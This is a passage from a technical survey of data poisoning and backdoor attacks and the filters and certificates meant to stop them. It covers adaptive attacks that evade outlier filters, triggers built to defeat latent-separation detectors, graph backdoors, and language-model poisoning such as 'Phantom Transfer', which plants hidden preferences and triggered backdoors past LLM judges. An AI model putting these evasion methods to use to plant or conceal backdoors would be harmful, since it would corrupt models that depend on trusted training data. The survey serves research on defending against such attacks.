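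A two-dimensional example shows how a harmful point can pass. Suppose the classes + and − have their centres at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the genuine points scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1.2 in every direction. The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between the centres, which puts 4.8% of points on the wrong side. An attacker adds several copies of a point at (0, 2) with the label +, and several copies of a point at (0, −2) with the label −. If each filter discards the most extreme 5% of a class, the cut-offs for genuine data and the scores of the poisoned points are:

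| Filter | Cut-off | Poisoned points |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre | 2.94 | 2.83 |
| Slab (distance along the line) | 2.35 | 2.00 |
| Low-rank reconstruction, one direction kept | 2.35 | 2.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | above 0 | 0, with six or more copies |

The training-loss filter can fail because the defender trains the model on the poisoned data. For a linear classifier f, the usual loss on a point labelled + is 1 − f(x), or zero if that is negative. With the original boundary, f(x) = x₁, the poisoned points have a loss of 1, so the filter would barely catch them. If there are enough copies of these points to tilt the boundary to f(x) = x₁ + x₂/2, their loss falls to 0. A genuine + point at (0.6, −2), which the original boundary classified correctly, now has a loss of 1.4. That is above the new cut-off of about 1.2, so the filter deletes the genuine point and keeps the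 poisoned ones. The tilted boundary misclassifies 6.8% of genuine points, up from 4.8%.

### Attacks built around the filters

Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clean training set, the test set, the defender's training procedure and all five filters. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender discarded 5% of each class and then trained a linear support vector machine. Because a real attacker might not know which filter to expect, Koh and colleagues tested each attack against all five filters, one at a time, and judged it by the filter that limited it most.

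The attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam-detection dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a dataset for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Older attacks designed without considering the filters failed against them.

The attacks combine two mechanisms. The first is placing the poisoned points close together. A point far from all genuine data looks normal to the nearest-neighbour filter if it has enough poisoned neighbours. A tight cluster can also determine one of the directions that the low-rank filter keeps, and it can shift the model towards fitting the poisoned points, which lowers their loss. Koh and colleagues proved that for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, an attacker can put all the poison at two locations, as in the example above, without weakening the attack. Without clustering, one of their attacks could no longer raise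 the error on Enron above 11% against the loss and low-rank filters.

Clustering does little against the distance and slab filters, which depend on averages over a whole class. For these, the attacker treats the cut-offs as constraints:

choose the poisoned points to maximise L_test( θ̂ ), with score(x, y) < τ_y for each of them,

where θ̂ minimises the training loss on the clean and poisoned data together

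Here τ_y is the filter's cut-off for class y. Apart from the constraint, this is the same two-level problem that a graph poisoner faces, and solving it takes just as much computation. An attack that followed the problem's gradient directly took 286 minutes to reach an error of 17% on Enron.

A faster method splits the problem in two. The attacker first picks "decoy" weights θ_d, which do badly on the test data but fit the training data fairly well, and then looks for poisoned points that would make the defender's training end there. Training ends where the total gradient is zero, so the poison has to cancel the gradient of the clean data:

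∇L_clean( θ_d ) + (1/n) · Σ ∇ℓ( θ_d; x, y ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the poisoned points, ℓ is the loss on one point, n is the number of clean examples and L_clean includes the penalty on large weights. This took 27 seconds. It also deals with the loss filter, because the attacker knows roughly which model will do the scoring and can choose points that this model fits well.

The attacks were weaker but still worked when the attacker knew less. When the attacker did not know the test set, the strongest attack raised the error on Enron to 19.0% instead of 23.7%. When the defender trained with a different loss function, or made only one pass over the data, four filters still failed, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. Its cut-off depends on the trained model, so an attacker who guesses the model wrongly also misjudges the filter. The attacks did less damage on two image datasets,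 for which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had computed an approximate upper limit on the damage in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017).

A stronger penalty on large weights generally made attacks against the distance filter more damaging, even though it limits the influence of any one example. The penalised model was less able to fit the poisoned and clean points at once, so it made more errors on the clean ones.

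All these models were linear, and the method assumes that the defender's training finds the best possible weights. Koh and colleagues left open whether the attacks would work as well on neural networks, where a poisoned set made for one random seed may fail with another.

### Moving the filter itself

The poison can also shift the centres, directions and cut-offs that a filter learns from the data. If poisoned points make up a share ε of the clean points in a class and all lie at a distance D from its centre, they move the centre towards themselves by

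D · ε / (1 + ε).

In the two-dimensional example, D is 2.83. With ε = 3%, the centre moves by only 0.08, but with ε = 30% it moves by 0.65. The attacker can then place the next points further out and repeat the process.

Koh and colleagues tried this by recomputing the filter after each round of the attack. On Enron, with 3% poison, recomputing made the attack only slightly more effective. On distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, with 30% poison, an attack that treated the filter as fixed raised the error by 1.1 percentage points, while one that kept recomputing it raised the error by 7.5. The slab filter was the vulnerable one, because a large amount of poison can rotate the line between the two centres. A defender who keeps the share of untrusted data small is therefore fairly safe from this part of the attack, but not from the rest.

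### Backdoors and the network's internal representation

The attacks so far try to raise the error on ordinary inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some training pictures and labels them as a target class. The trained network then puts any picture with the trigger into that class but otherwise behaves normally, so the defender cannot detect the attack by looking for a drop in accuracy.

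The two best-known filters against backdoors examine the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that one of its later layers computes for a picture. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue that the network learns to amplify the trigger because the trigger alone predicts the label. The trigger is too faint for their method to find in the pixels, but in a later layer the poisoned pictures are separated from the clean ones.

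Their filter first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, it then computes the average representation and finds the direction v in which the representations vary most. The score of picture i is

τ_i = ( (R_i − R̄) · v )²,

where R_i is its representation and R̄ is the class average. If the defender expects at most k poisoned pictures, the filter removes the 1.5 · k with the highest scores from each class, and the defender trains a new network on the rest.

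Tran and colleagues prove that this direction separates the two groups if their averages are far enough apart:

‖ μ_clean − μ_poison ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² limits the variance of each group in every direction. With 5% of poison, the averages have to be about 11σ apart, and with 1%, about 24σ. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but it shows that the guarantee weakens as the poison gets rarer.

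On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the filter worked very well. In one test, the attacker added 500 poisoned pictures to the 5,000 genuine ones labelled "bird". Before filtering, the network classified 89.8% of aeroplane pictures containing the trigger as birds. The filter removed all but seven of the poisoned pictures. After retraining, the network made this mistake 1.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never seen the poison. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not suffer. Tran and colleagues described the traces that the filter detects as a barrier to designing backdoor attacks, since an undetectable attack would have to prevent the network from producing them.

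Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take a similar approach in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They argue that a network gives clean and poisoned pictures the same label for different reasons. It identifies a real speed-limit sign from that sign's features, but labels a poisoned stop sign as a speed limit from the features of a stop sign plus a sticker. Activation clustering takes the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to a few dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. Clean classes tended to split into clusters of similar size, while the poison almost always ended up in a cluster of its own, so a small cluster is suspicious. The defender can check by training a new model without that cluster and seeing whether it labels the removed pictures differently.

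Both filters rely on clean and poisoned examples separating inside the network. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) provided an early counterexample, using poisoned pictures that are correctly labelled and have no visible trigger. Each target class contained 100 poisoned pictures. The spectral filter was given the target class and flagged 135 pictures per test, but in most tests none of these was poisoned.

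### Breaking the separation

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the separation between poisoned and clean examples in the model's latent space. Their attacker knows that the defender relies on this separation, but controls only a small part of the training data and cannot control how the model is trained.

The attack keeps the true label on some pictures with the trigger, so the network cannot simply learn that the trigger means the target class. Its output has to depend on both the trigger and the rest of the picture, which mixes the two kinds of evidence in its representation. This change alone would also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker uses faint triggers in the training data and a stronger version on the finished network. The training triggers also vary from picture to picture, which keeps the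 poisoned pictures from forming one tight cluster.

Qi and colleagues tested four filters on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled pictures among 50,000. SCAn and SPECTRE are later filters based on the same assumption. BadNet is an ordinary patch attack, Adaptive-Blend mixes a faint image into each picture, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches. Each cell gives the share of mislabelled pictures the filter removed, followed by the attack's success rate after retraining, both in per cent.

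| Filter | BadNet | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 99.9 | – / 76.5 | – / 97.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 / 1.3 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 10.0 / 93.1 |
| Activation clustering | 100.0 / 1.1 | 0.0 / 76.0 | 0.0 / 97.5 |
| SCAn | 99.1 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 78.2 | 0.0 / 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 100.0 / 0.8 | 6.9 / 69.0 | 0.0 / 94.8 |

SPECTRE's failure is the most informative, because it had removed at least 96% of the poison in each of six ordinary attacks. Activation clustering was already unreliable, having missed all of the poison in two of those six. One attack design defeated all four filters because it targeted an assumption they share. The two fixed graph filters rest on different assumptions, so each had needed a separate attack.

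Adaptive-Blend's evasive design made it less successful than the ordinary blending attack even with no filter (76.5% against 89.0%), while Adaptive-Patch lost almost no effectiveness. Both parts of the design helped the attacks avoid detection. SPECTRE found 67.3% of the poison in Adaptive-Blend without the correctly labelled pictures, and 28.0% without the varied, weaker triggers. The attacks also became easier to detect with around 1,000 mislabelled pictures, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the design.

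The two groups still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues found the best dividing line using labels that marked each picture as clean or poisoned. A better filter might exploit that difference, but a defender does not have those labels. Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

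### The same contest on graphs

A graph backdoor usually uses a few extra nodes as its trigger. The attacker links them to some training nodes, which get the target label, and later links similar nodes to any node they want the model to misclassify. Researchers have since alternated between developing filters that catch these triggers and triggers that evade the filters.

The first filter in the sequence, Prune, deletes edges between nodes with low cosine similarity, much like the Jaccard filter. According to *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), it greatly reduced the success of early triggers. UGBA, a 2023 attack, was designed to pass this check by adding nodes that resemble the nodes they attach to.

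A node can resemble one of its neighbours and still be unusual for the graph as a whole. The next filter, outlier detection (OD), trains a network to compress and reconstruct the graph's nodes and removes those it reconstructs badly. The 2024 attack DPGBA counters this filter with triggers that match the distribution of the genuine data.

Unlike earlier defences, RIGBD (2025) finds suspicious nodes without assuming what the trigger looks like. It runs the model several times with links deleted at random and, as *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* explains, looks for nodes whose predictions vary a lot between runs. It then trains the model to be less confident that these nodes belong to the attacker's class.

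Suppose a poisoned node gets a probability of 0.95 for the target class when its trigger is attached and 0.05 when it is not. If the trigger hangs on a single link and each run deletes half of the links, the variance is

0.5 · 0.5 · (0.95 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.20.

A genuine node whose probability moves between 0.9 and 0.8 has a variance of 0.0025. This filter is a better idea than the two earlier ones because the contrast holds however natural the trigger looks. But the filter depends on the trigger being easy to detach. If four links attached the trigger, it would disappear in only one run out of sixteen, and the variance would fall to about 0.05.

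*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) introduces a later attack, CP-GBA, whose triggers are meant to work across different ways of training a graph model. Its tests include the defences Prune, OD and RIGBD, and it reports high success rates, above those of the attacks UGBA and DPGBA. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* states that existing defences often delete many clean nodes or leave part of the backdoor in place.

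### Training text for language models

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can read, which makes automatic filtering attractive but also makes poisoned documents harder to find. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents can compromise a model, however much clean text it also learns from.

Suppose 300 poisoned documents are enough for an attack and the training set has 100 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would discard about a million of them to remove at most 300 poisoned ones. If it caught 90% of the poison, an attacker who knew this could plant 3,000 documents so that 300 got through. Outlier methods have a further problem because they rely on the poison being a noticeable share of the data. With 300 poisoned documents in 100 million, the condition of Tran and colleagues, taken literally,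 would require the clean and poisoned groups to be about 1,400σ apart.

The filters that developers already use were designed to remove junk, and they do not reliably remove poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested them on text from Poison Fountain, a campaign that feeds corrupted text to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. A widely used quality classifier rated 42.6% of this text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. The classifier scored how well written the text looked, which errors of substance did not affect.

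The paper also compared three published sets of poisoned text with clean versions of the same text. The sets targeted a review classifier, a code-completion model and a chatbot. The shares of poisoned and clean text that survived filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes the poisoned text survived more often. A filter that measures how predictable each text is penalised the rare trigger words in the reviews, but the published filtering pipelines don't include that filter.

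Purpose-built detectors have not done much better on fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of examples used to adapt a trained model to a task. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in which a contributor plants examples to extract proprietary data. The paper tests three anomaly detectors and a language model that judges quality on a mix of 100 planted examples and 5,040 harmless ones. Each anomaly detector flagged the most suspicious 2% of examples, roughly the true share of poison. Most configurations found none of the planted examples, and the best one missed more than half.

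New filters can show much better results than this before anyone has designed attacks against them. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned pictures, suppressed a range of attacks in tests of 19 configurations, without needing to know how much poison to expect. The paper lists adaptive attacks and false alarms on clean data among the remaining limits.

### When the text contains nothing to find

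All these filters look for something visible in the examples, but examples may pass on a trait without showing any sign of it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They had one model with a particular trait generate unrelated data, then trained a second model on that data. In one case, training on strings of numbers gave the second model a liking for owls. The effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families, which seemed to limit its use to an attacker.

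Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, largely overcame that limit. They told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer about 52,000 everyday requests concisely. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which a language model judge detected any favour towards it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. Models from other families trained on it still picked up the preference, and often named the target when asked for their favourite country, leader or religion.

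The defenders in these tests knew a great deal about the attack. One judge was given a full description of it, including the target and the teacher model, but flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The same kind of judge had found every example of several other attacks, including one that hid information in a secret code, so it was not simply a poor filter. The table gives the percentage of answers naming the target after GPT-4.1 Mini trained on the filtered data. Models trained on clean data scored close to zero.

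| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Judge that knows the attack | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

Rewriting cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%, although it had no effect on the figure for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues therefore understate what rewriting can do when they call the effect of even the strongest defences marginal. The classifier, which was trained on real samples of the poison, stopped one attack out of four.

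Two features of the design favour the attacker. First, the same model served as judge for both sides, screening the data for the attacker and then filtering it for the defender, so it had already removed most of the traces it could detect. It is fair to assume that an attacker who knows the filter would do this, as in the attacks on the Jaccard filter, but a different judge might find more. Second, every example in these datasets was poisoned. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for a minority that differs from the rest, and here there was no clean majority for comparison, so the failure of these two methods is little evidence of how they would perform on a mixed dataset.

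The judge and the rewriting also failed to prevent a backdoor in a test where half the training examples were poisoned. The model favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Ronald Reagan, though neither subject appeared openly in the training data.

The method's main practical limit is the amount of poison it needs. Its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, in contrast to what Souly and colleagues found. 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. An attacker could hardly supply such a large share of a web-scale training set, but could supply it in a fine-tuning set that a company buys or downloads whole.

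Draganov and colleagues recommend checking the trained model as well as the data. When they asked the models directly about their preferences, a judge found something odd in every test of the plain attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective against the backdoor, which stays mostly hidden until a question mentions its trigger.

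## What can be guaranteed and what no filter can decide

A filter can hold up in three senses. The weakest is that nobody has broken it yet, which is true of any filter when it first appears. GPR-GAE holds up in this sense. Its designers' adaptive attacks did not defeat it, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite it as a successful defence in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, but they did not attack it themselves.

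A filter's robustness is more credible if the filter survives serious adaptive attacks by other researchers. The Jaccard filter, the low-rank filter and ProGNN all failed this test. Even a filter that passed would have no guarantee, because attacks give only an upper bound on robustness.

The strongest guarantee is a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction or push the error above a bound. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, call certificates "by definition unbreakable", but this holds only for the attacks covered by the proof. A certificate for 20 changed links does not cover 21, and one against evasion does not cover poisoning. A certificate can also be correct but useless if a simpler model would guarantee more.

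### A certificate for a filter

Steinhardt and colleagues certified a filter that discards outliers from a training set. Their attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds εn poisoned points to the n clean ones. The defender discards every point outside a permitted region F, then trains a linear classifier on the rest.

The bound rests on a simple fact about training. The defender's model has the lowest possible total loss on the data it was given, so its loss there cannot exceed that of any other model θ. The poisoned points can add at most ε times the worst loss that θ has on any point in F. Whatever the attacker does, the defender's average loss on clean data is therefore at most about

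U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε · (largest loss of θ on any point in F).

This holds for every θ, so the defender can search for the θ that gives the lowest bound.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how the filter enters the bound. The classes have their centres at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the filter discards points more than 2.94 from their class centre. For the original classifier f(x) = x₁, the average loss on clean data is 0.136. The worst point labelled + that passes the filter is at (−0.94, 0), where the loss is 1.94. With 3% of poison,

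U = 0.136 + 0.03 · 1.94 ≈ 0.19.

Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so no attack can push the error above about 19%. Without the filter, the attacker could place a point at any distance, and there would be no bound. With 30% poison, the same calculation gives a bound of 72%, which guarantees very little.

To find a good θ, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly pick the permitted point with the highest loss and adjust the model to reduce it. The points they pick form an attack. For a filter fixed in advance, the damage from this attack approaches the bound as the dataset grows, if the algorithm can find the worst point at each step. The method therefore gives both a bound and a way to check how loose it is.

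They first tested a filter that knew the true class centres, which no real defender knows. On two image tasks, telling handwritten ones from sevens and dogs from fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. But on the IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker has many ways to write a harmful review that stays near the centre of its class. Koh and colleagues later raised the error to 29% with the same share of poison.

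When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image tasks with up to 5% poison. With 30% poison, their attack moved the centres far enough to raise the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on test data.
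- The filter removes few clean points that matter to the model.
- The loss is convex, so training always finds the best weights. This excludes neural networks, where an attacker might steer training towards a poor solution.
- Whoever computes the bound has the clean data.

Because of the last assumption, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the method for comparing defences during design, not for guaranteeing a deployed system. The method also limits only the average loss, so any particular email or picture may still get the wrong label.

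### Voting over random versions of a graph

Most later certificates protect individual predictions without a filter. Bojchevski and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each existing link with one probability and adding each missing link with another. A GNN classifies the node in every copy, and the most common topic becomes the prediction.

A simplified case shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose each copy loses every link with probability 0.8 and gains none, and the correct topic wins 98% of the votes on the clean graph. An attacker then adds r links. In a share 0.8ʳ of the copies, all the false links disappear, and those copies look exactly like random copies of the clean graph. The correct topic therefore keeps at least 0.98 · 0.8ʳ of the votes:

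| False links added | Guaranteed share of votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4% |
| 2 | 62.7% |
| 3 | 50.2% |
| 4 | 40.1% |

The prediction is safe against three added links but not against four.

The certificate gives a larger number when read in the other direction, starting from a graph that may already contain false links. Suppose one topic wins 98% of the votes on that graph. If r of the links are false, the share of votes against that topic on the clean graph is at most 0.02 / 0.8ʳ, which stays below half for r up to 14, so 14 false links cannot have changed the result. Bojchevski and colleagues consider this reading more useful because attackers find it easier to add links than to remove them. But a successful attack makes the vote closer, so a node under attack is less likely to reach 98%.

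Nobody can run the GNN on every possible copy, so Bojchevski and colleagues sampled a million, and their certificate holds with 99% confidence. They needed separate probabilities for deleting and adding links because real graphs have few links. Flipping each entry of the Cora ML adjacency matrix with a probability of 1% would add about 28 random links per node, and the original graph would be lost among them.

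In their experiments, added links were the hardest attack to certify, and they concluded that none of the GNNs was really robust. The certificate covers only evasion, because it takes the GNN's weights as given.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies against poisoning by splitting the training set into k parts and training a separate classifier on each. A hash function assigns each example to a part using a number computed by a fixed rule from that example alone. An attacker who adds an example therefore changes only one part, and at most one classifier's vote.

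Suppose there are 100 parts, and a picture gets 70 votes for "cat" and 30 for "dog". In the worst case, each change moves one vote from "cat" to "dog" and narrows the gap by two:

| Changes | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 19 | 51 | 49 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 21 | 49 | 51 |

"Cat" survives 20 changes if the rule for ties favours it, and 19 otherwise. In general, the number is

⌊ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2 ⌋,

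where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would not. With more than two classes, the defender uses the rival that gives the smallest result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. Even a unanimous vote of 100 classifiers survives only about 50 changes.

This robustness comes from voting rather than from detecting poisoned examples, and a single poisoned example may still ruin the classifier trained on it. An attacker who knows the hash function gains nothing beyond what the proof already allows, because the defence has no test that poisoned examples must pass.

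The drawback is that each classifier learns from very little data. The last column of the table gives the number of training images an attacker could add or remove while half of all test images were still guaranteed to get the correct label. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
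| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so the classifiers still work when MNIST is split into thousands of parts. On CIFAR-10, using more parts made the classifiers so much worse that the guarantee shrank. The guarantee there covers nine images out of 50,000, which is very few.

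The certificate extends to backdoors as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several classifiers. Better voting schemes may not add much more. If a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, splitting the data and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided each classifier is trained in the most data-efficient way.

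### Certificates for graphs

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the links of a graph. A hash function assigns each link to one of several subgraphs, a trained classifier labels each subgraph, and each label counts as a vote. The method classifies whole graphs, such as molecules or programs, and protects against changes made after training.

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extended it to single nodes and to attackers who add fake nodes. A fake node with a hundred links could corrupt a hundred subgraphs if the hash function put each link in a different one. *AGNNCert* therefore treats each link as two one-way links and puts all the links leaving a given node in the same subgraph, so a fake node affects only one vote, however many links it has.

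*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents PGNNCert, whose guarantee covers poisoning because it trains a new GNN on each subgraph. This multiplies the training compute by the number of subgraphs, which was 50 or 60 in the paper's tests. Without an attack, splitting the graph lowered accuracy only modestly, from 73% to 68% on Cora ML.

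That small loss is less reassuring than it looks. Gosch and colleagues compared PGNNCert with a network that ignores links and is therefore unaffected by changes to them. PGNNCert's certified accuracy was lower than that network's accuracy on every dataset they tried, so a defender worried only about false links would get a better guarantee by not using the graph at all.

Citation graphs have too few links to divide among hundreds of subgraphs. Cora ML has 7,981, so 800 subgraphs would get about ten each, spread over 2,810 papers. Gosch and colleagues found that, with more than about 30 subgraphs, a plain vote on Cora ML was less accurate than the network that uses no links.

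Their own method, ST-GPA, fills the gaps with artificial links. On each subgraph, it

1. trains a GNN to predict every paper's topic,
2. adds links between papers that the GNN confidently assigns to the same topic, often many more links than the original graph had, and
3. trains a second GNN on the enlarged subgraph, which casts the vote.

The artificial links depend only on that subgraph's own links and on the papers' words and labels, which the proof assumes are clean. One false link therefore still affects only one vote.

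The table compares the three certificates for node classification. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes with a correct prediction that no attack of the given size can change.

| Method | Attack covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AGNNCert | Evasion, through links, nodes or features | About 70% certified accuracy at 200 changed links |
| PGNNCert | Poisoning, through links, nodes or features | 58.8% certified accuracy on Cora ML at a size of 25, with 60 parts |
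| ST-GPA | Poisoning, through links | Up to 400 changed links, with 800 parts |

In the table's version of PGNNCert, a changed link counts twice towards the size and a changed node once. The 400 for ST-GPA is a maximum, equal to 5% of the links in Cora ML, and only nodes with a nearly unanimous vote come close to it.

ST-GPA is the first of these methods to beat the network without links under poisoning, but its margin is small. Without an attack, its accuracy was around 76%, while the network without links reached 74.0% on Cora ML and 73.1% on PubMed. Each subgraph has only about ten genuine links, so the first GNN must rely almost entirely on the papers' words, and the artificial links are based on its predictions. Much of the method's robustness probably comes from replacing the untrusted graph with one built from trusted data.

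It also depends on homophily. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when at least 60% of links joined nodes of the same class. The search for artificial links was too slow for the arXiv graph.

Such a vote may be more robust than its certificate guarantees. When Gosch and colleagues attacked ST-GPA with graphs that Meta-PGD had altered to fool a GCN, its accuracy barely changed. However, this was a transfer attack. To build an adaptive one, an attacker would have to work out how changes to the graph affect hundreds of separately trained networks, and nobody has done this yet.

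Other certificates cover attackers who do not change the links. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) certifies GNNs against poisoned node features. According to Gosch and colleagues, it applies only to networks of infinite width, a mathematical idealisation. A later extension to false training labels has the same restriction and can handle at most 100 to 200 labels. ST-GPA can also divide the labels instead of the links, and its guarantees were then similar to the extension's on a two-class version of Cora ML. When an attacker changed 5% of the labels, the certified accuracy was 68.7% for the extension and 66.5% for ST-GPA. At 10%, it was 32.6% and 36.2%.

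### Can the data alone reveal a backdoor?

Voting avoids having to decide which examples are poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, for backdoors, no filter can make this decision in general.

Suppose that 500 pictures labelled "bird" have a small yellow square in one corner. An attacker may have added the square as a trigger, or a photographer who specialises in birds may mark all her pictures that way. If the training set is identical in both cases, a filter that uses only the data must treat both the same way. Deleting the pictures destroys good data if the photographer added the square, and keeping them lets the backdoor through if the attacker did.

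The argument holds only if the filter has no information apart from the data, the defender has no reason to prefer one explanation over another, and the poisoned data could have arisen naturally.

The last premise fails for careless attacks. If the marked pictures labelled as birds show aeroplanes, they can't be explained as a bird photographer's work. But even this conclusion assumes that genuine labels are mostly right, and an attacker can avoid the mismatch by using correctly labelled pictures, as the hidden-trigger attack did.

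Designers of practical filters reject the premise about the defender, usually without saying so. Spectral signatures, for example, rely on poisoned pictures forming a separate group inside the network. Khaddaj and colleagues state their own assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and derive a new detection method from it. Their result therefore allows filters that work under stated assumptions, but it also shows an attacker which assumptions to violate. Qi and colleagues already used weaker triggers in training than on the finished network, and the same trick might keep a backdoor from being the strongest feature.

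Similar reasoning applies to links. Many genuine links cross topics, so a false link between two papers with similar words could easily be mistaken for a real citation. A filter can remove links that would be very unusual in a genuine graph, but it has no basis for removing links that are harmful but ordinary.

### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting whether someone has tampered with an input is closely related to classifying it correctly despite the tampering. Given a detector robust to changes of size ε, one can build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

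The construction uses the detector as a guide. Given an input that an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2, the new classifier

1. searches all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and
2. returns the label that the original classifier gives to that input.

The search always succeeds, because the clean input is within range and the detector accepts it. Any other input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one. Within that distance, a robust detector rejects every input that the original classifier misclassifies, so its label for the input found must be correct.

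The search is too slow to be practical. On the smaller Cora ML, a detector robust to ten link changes would give a classifier robust to five, but there are about 2 × 10³⁰ ways to change exactly five links. Robust detection could therefore still take much less computing time than robust classification. The result rules out a robust detector only when no classifier, however slow, could be robust to changes half as large. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did.

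Tramèr used this to check published claims about 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Weak tests are a more likely explanation than 12 unrecognised breakthroughs.

The result applies less to most of the graph filters described earlier. It concerns detectors that reject an entire input at prediction time, whereas an edge filter repairs the graph and passes it on. A filter and a GNN together form a classifier, so a claim that the filter is robust is already a claim about robust classification. The result also does not cover poisoning, where the attacker also influences the detector's training.

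### Information the attacker cannot change

Both arguments assume that the filter uses only the data it is filtering. A defender can do better with other information that the attacker cannot alter. In the photographer's case, a small set of trusted bird pictures without yellow squares would be evidence that the squares are a trigger, and a record of who took each picture could settle whether they are.

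In the digit experiments of Steinhardt and colleagues, the filter failed only when it had to learn the class centres from heavily poisoned data. This suggests that trusted data can help, since a defender could estimate those centres from a modest set of verified examples. But trusted centres did not protect the IMDB classifier.

Trusted data also strengthens voting defences. Levine and Feizi tested a version of their method for attackers who can change only labels. Because the images can then be trusted, every classifier learns general features from all of them, and only the labels are divided. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version was 89.02% accurate without an attack, compared with 44.52% for the ordinary method. Half of the test images were safe against 392 false labels. The earlier figure of nine is not directly comparable, because it assumes a stronger attacker who can add images.

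Provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from, could help in a similar way. A filter might accept only links that existed before a certain date or came from verified users. An attacker can get past the Jaccard filter by choosing links between similar papers, but to get past this rule, they would have to forge the record or take over a trusted source. However, the rule would exclude honest newcomers, and it would fail if a trusted source passed on bad data.

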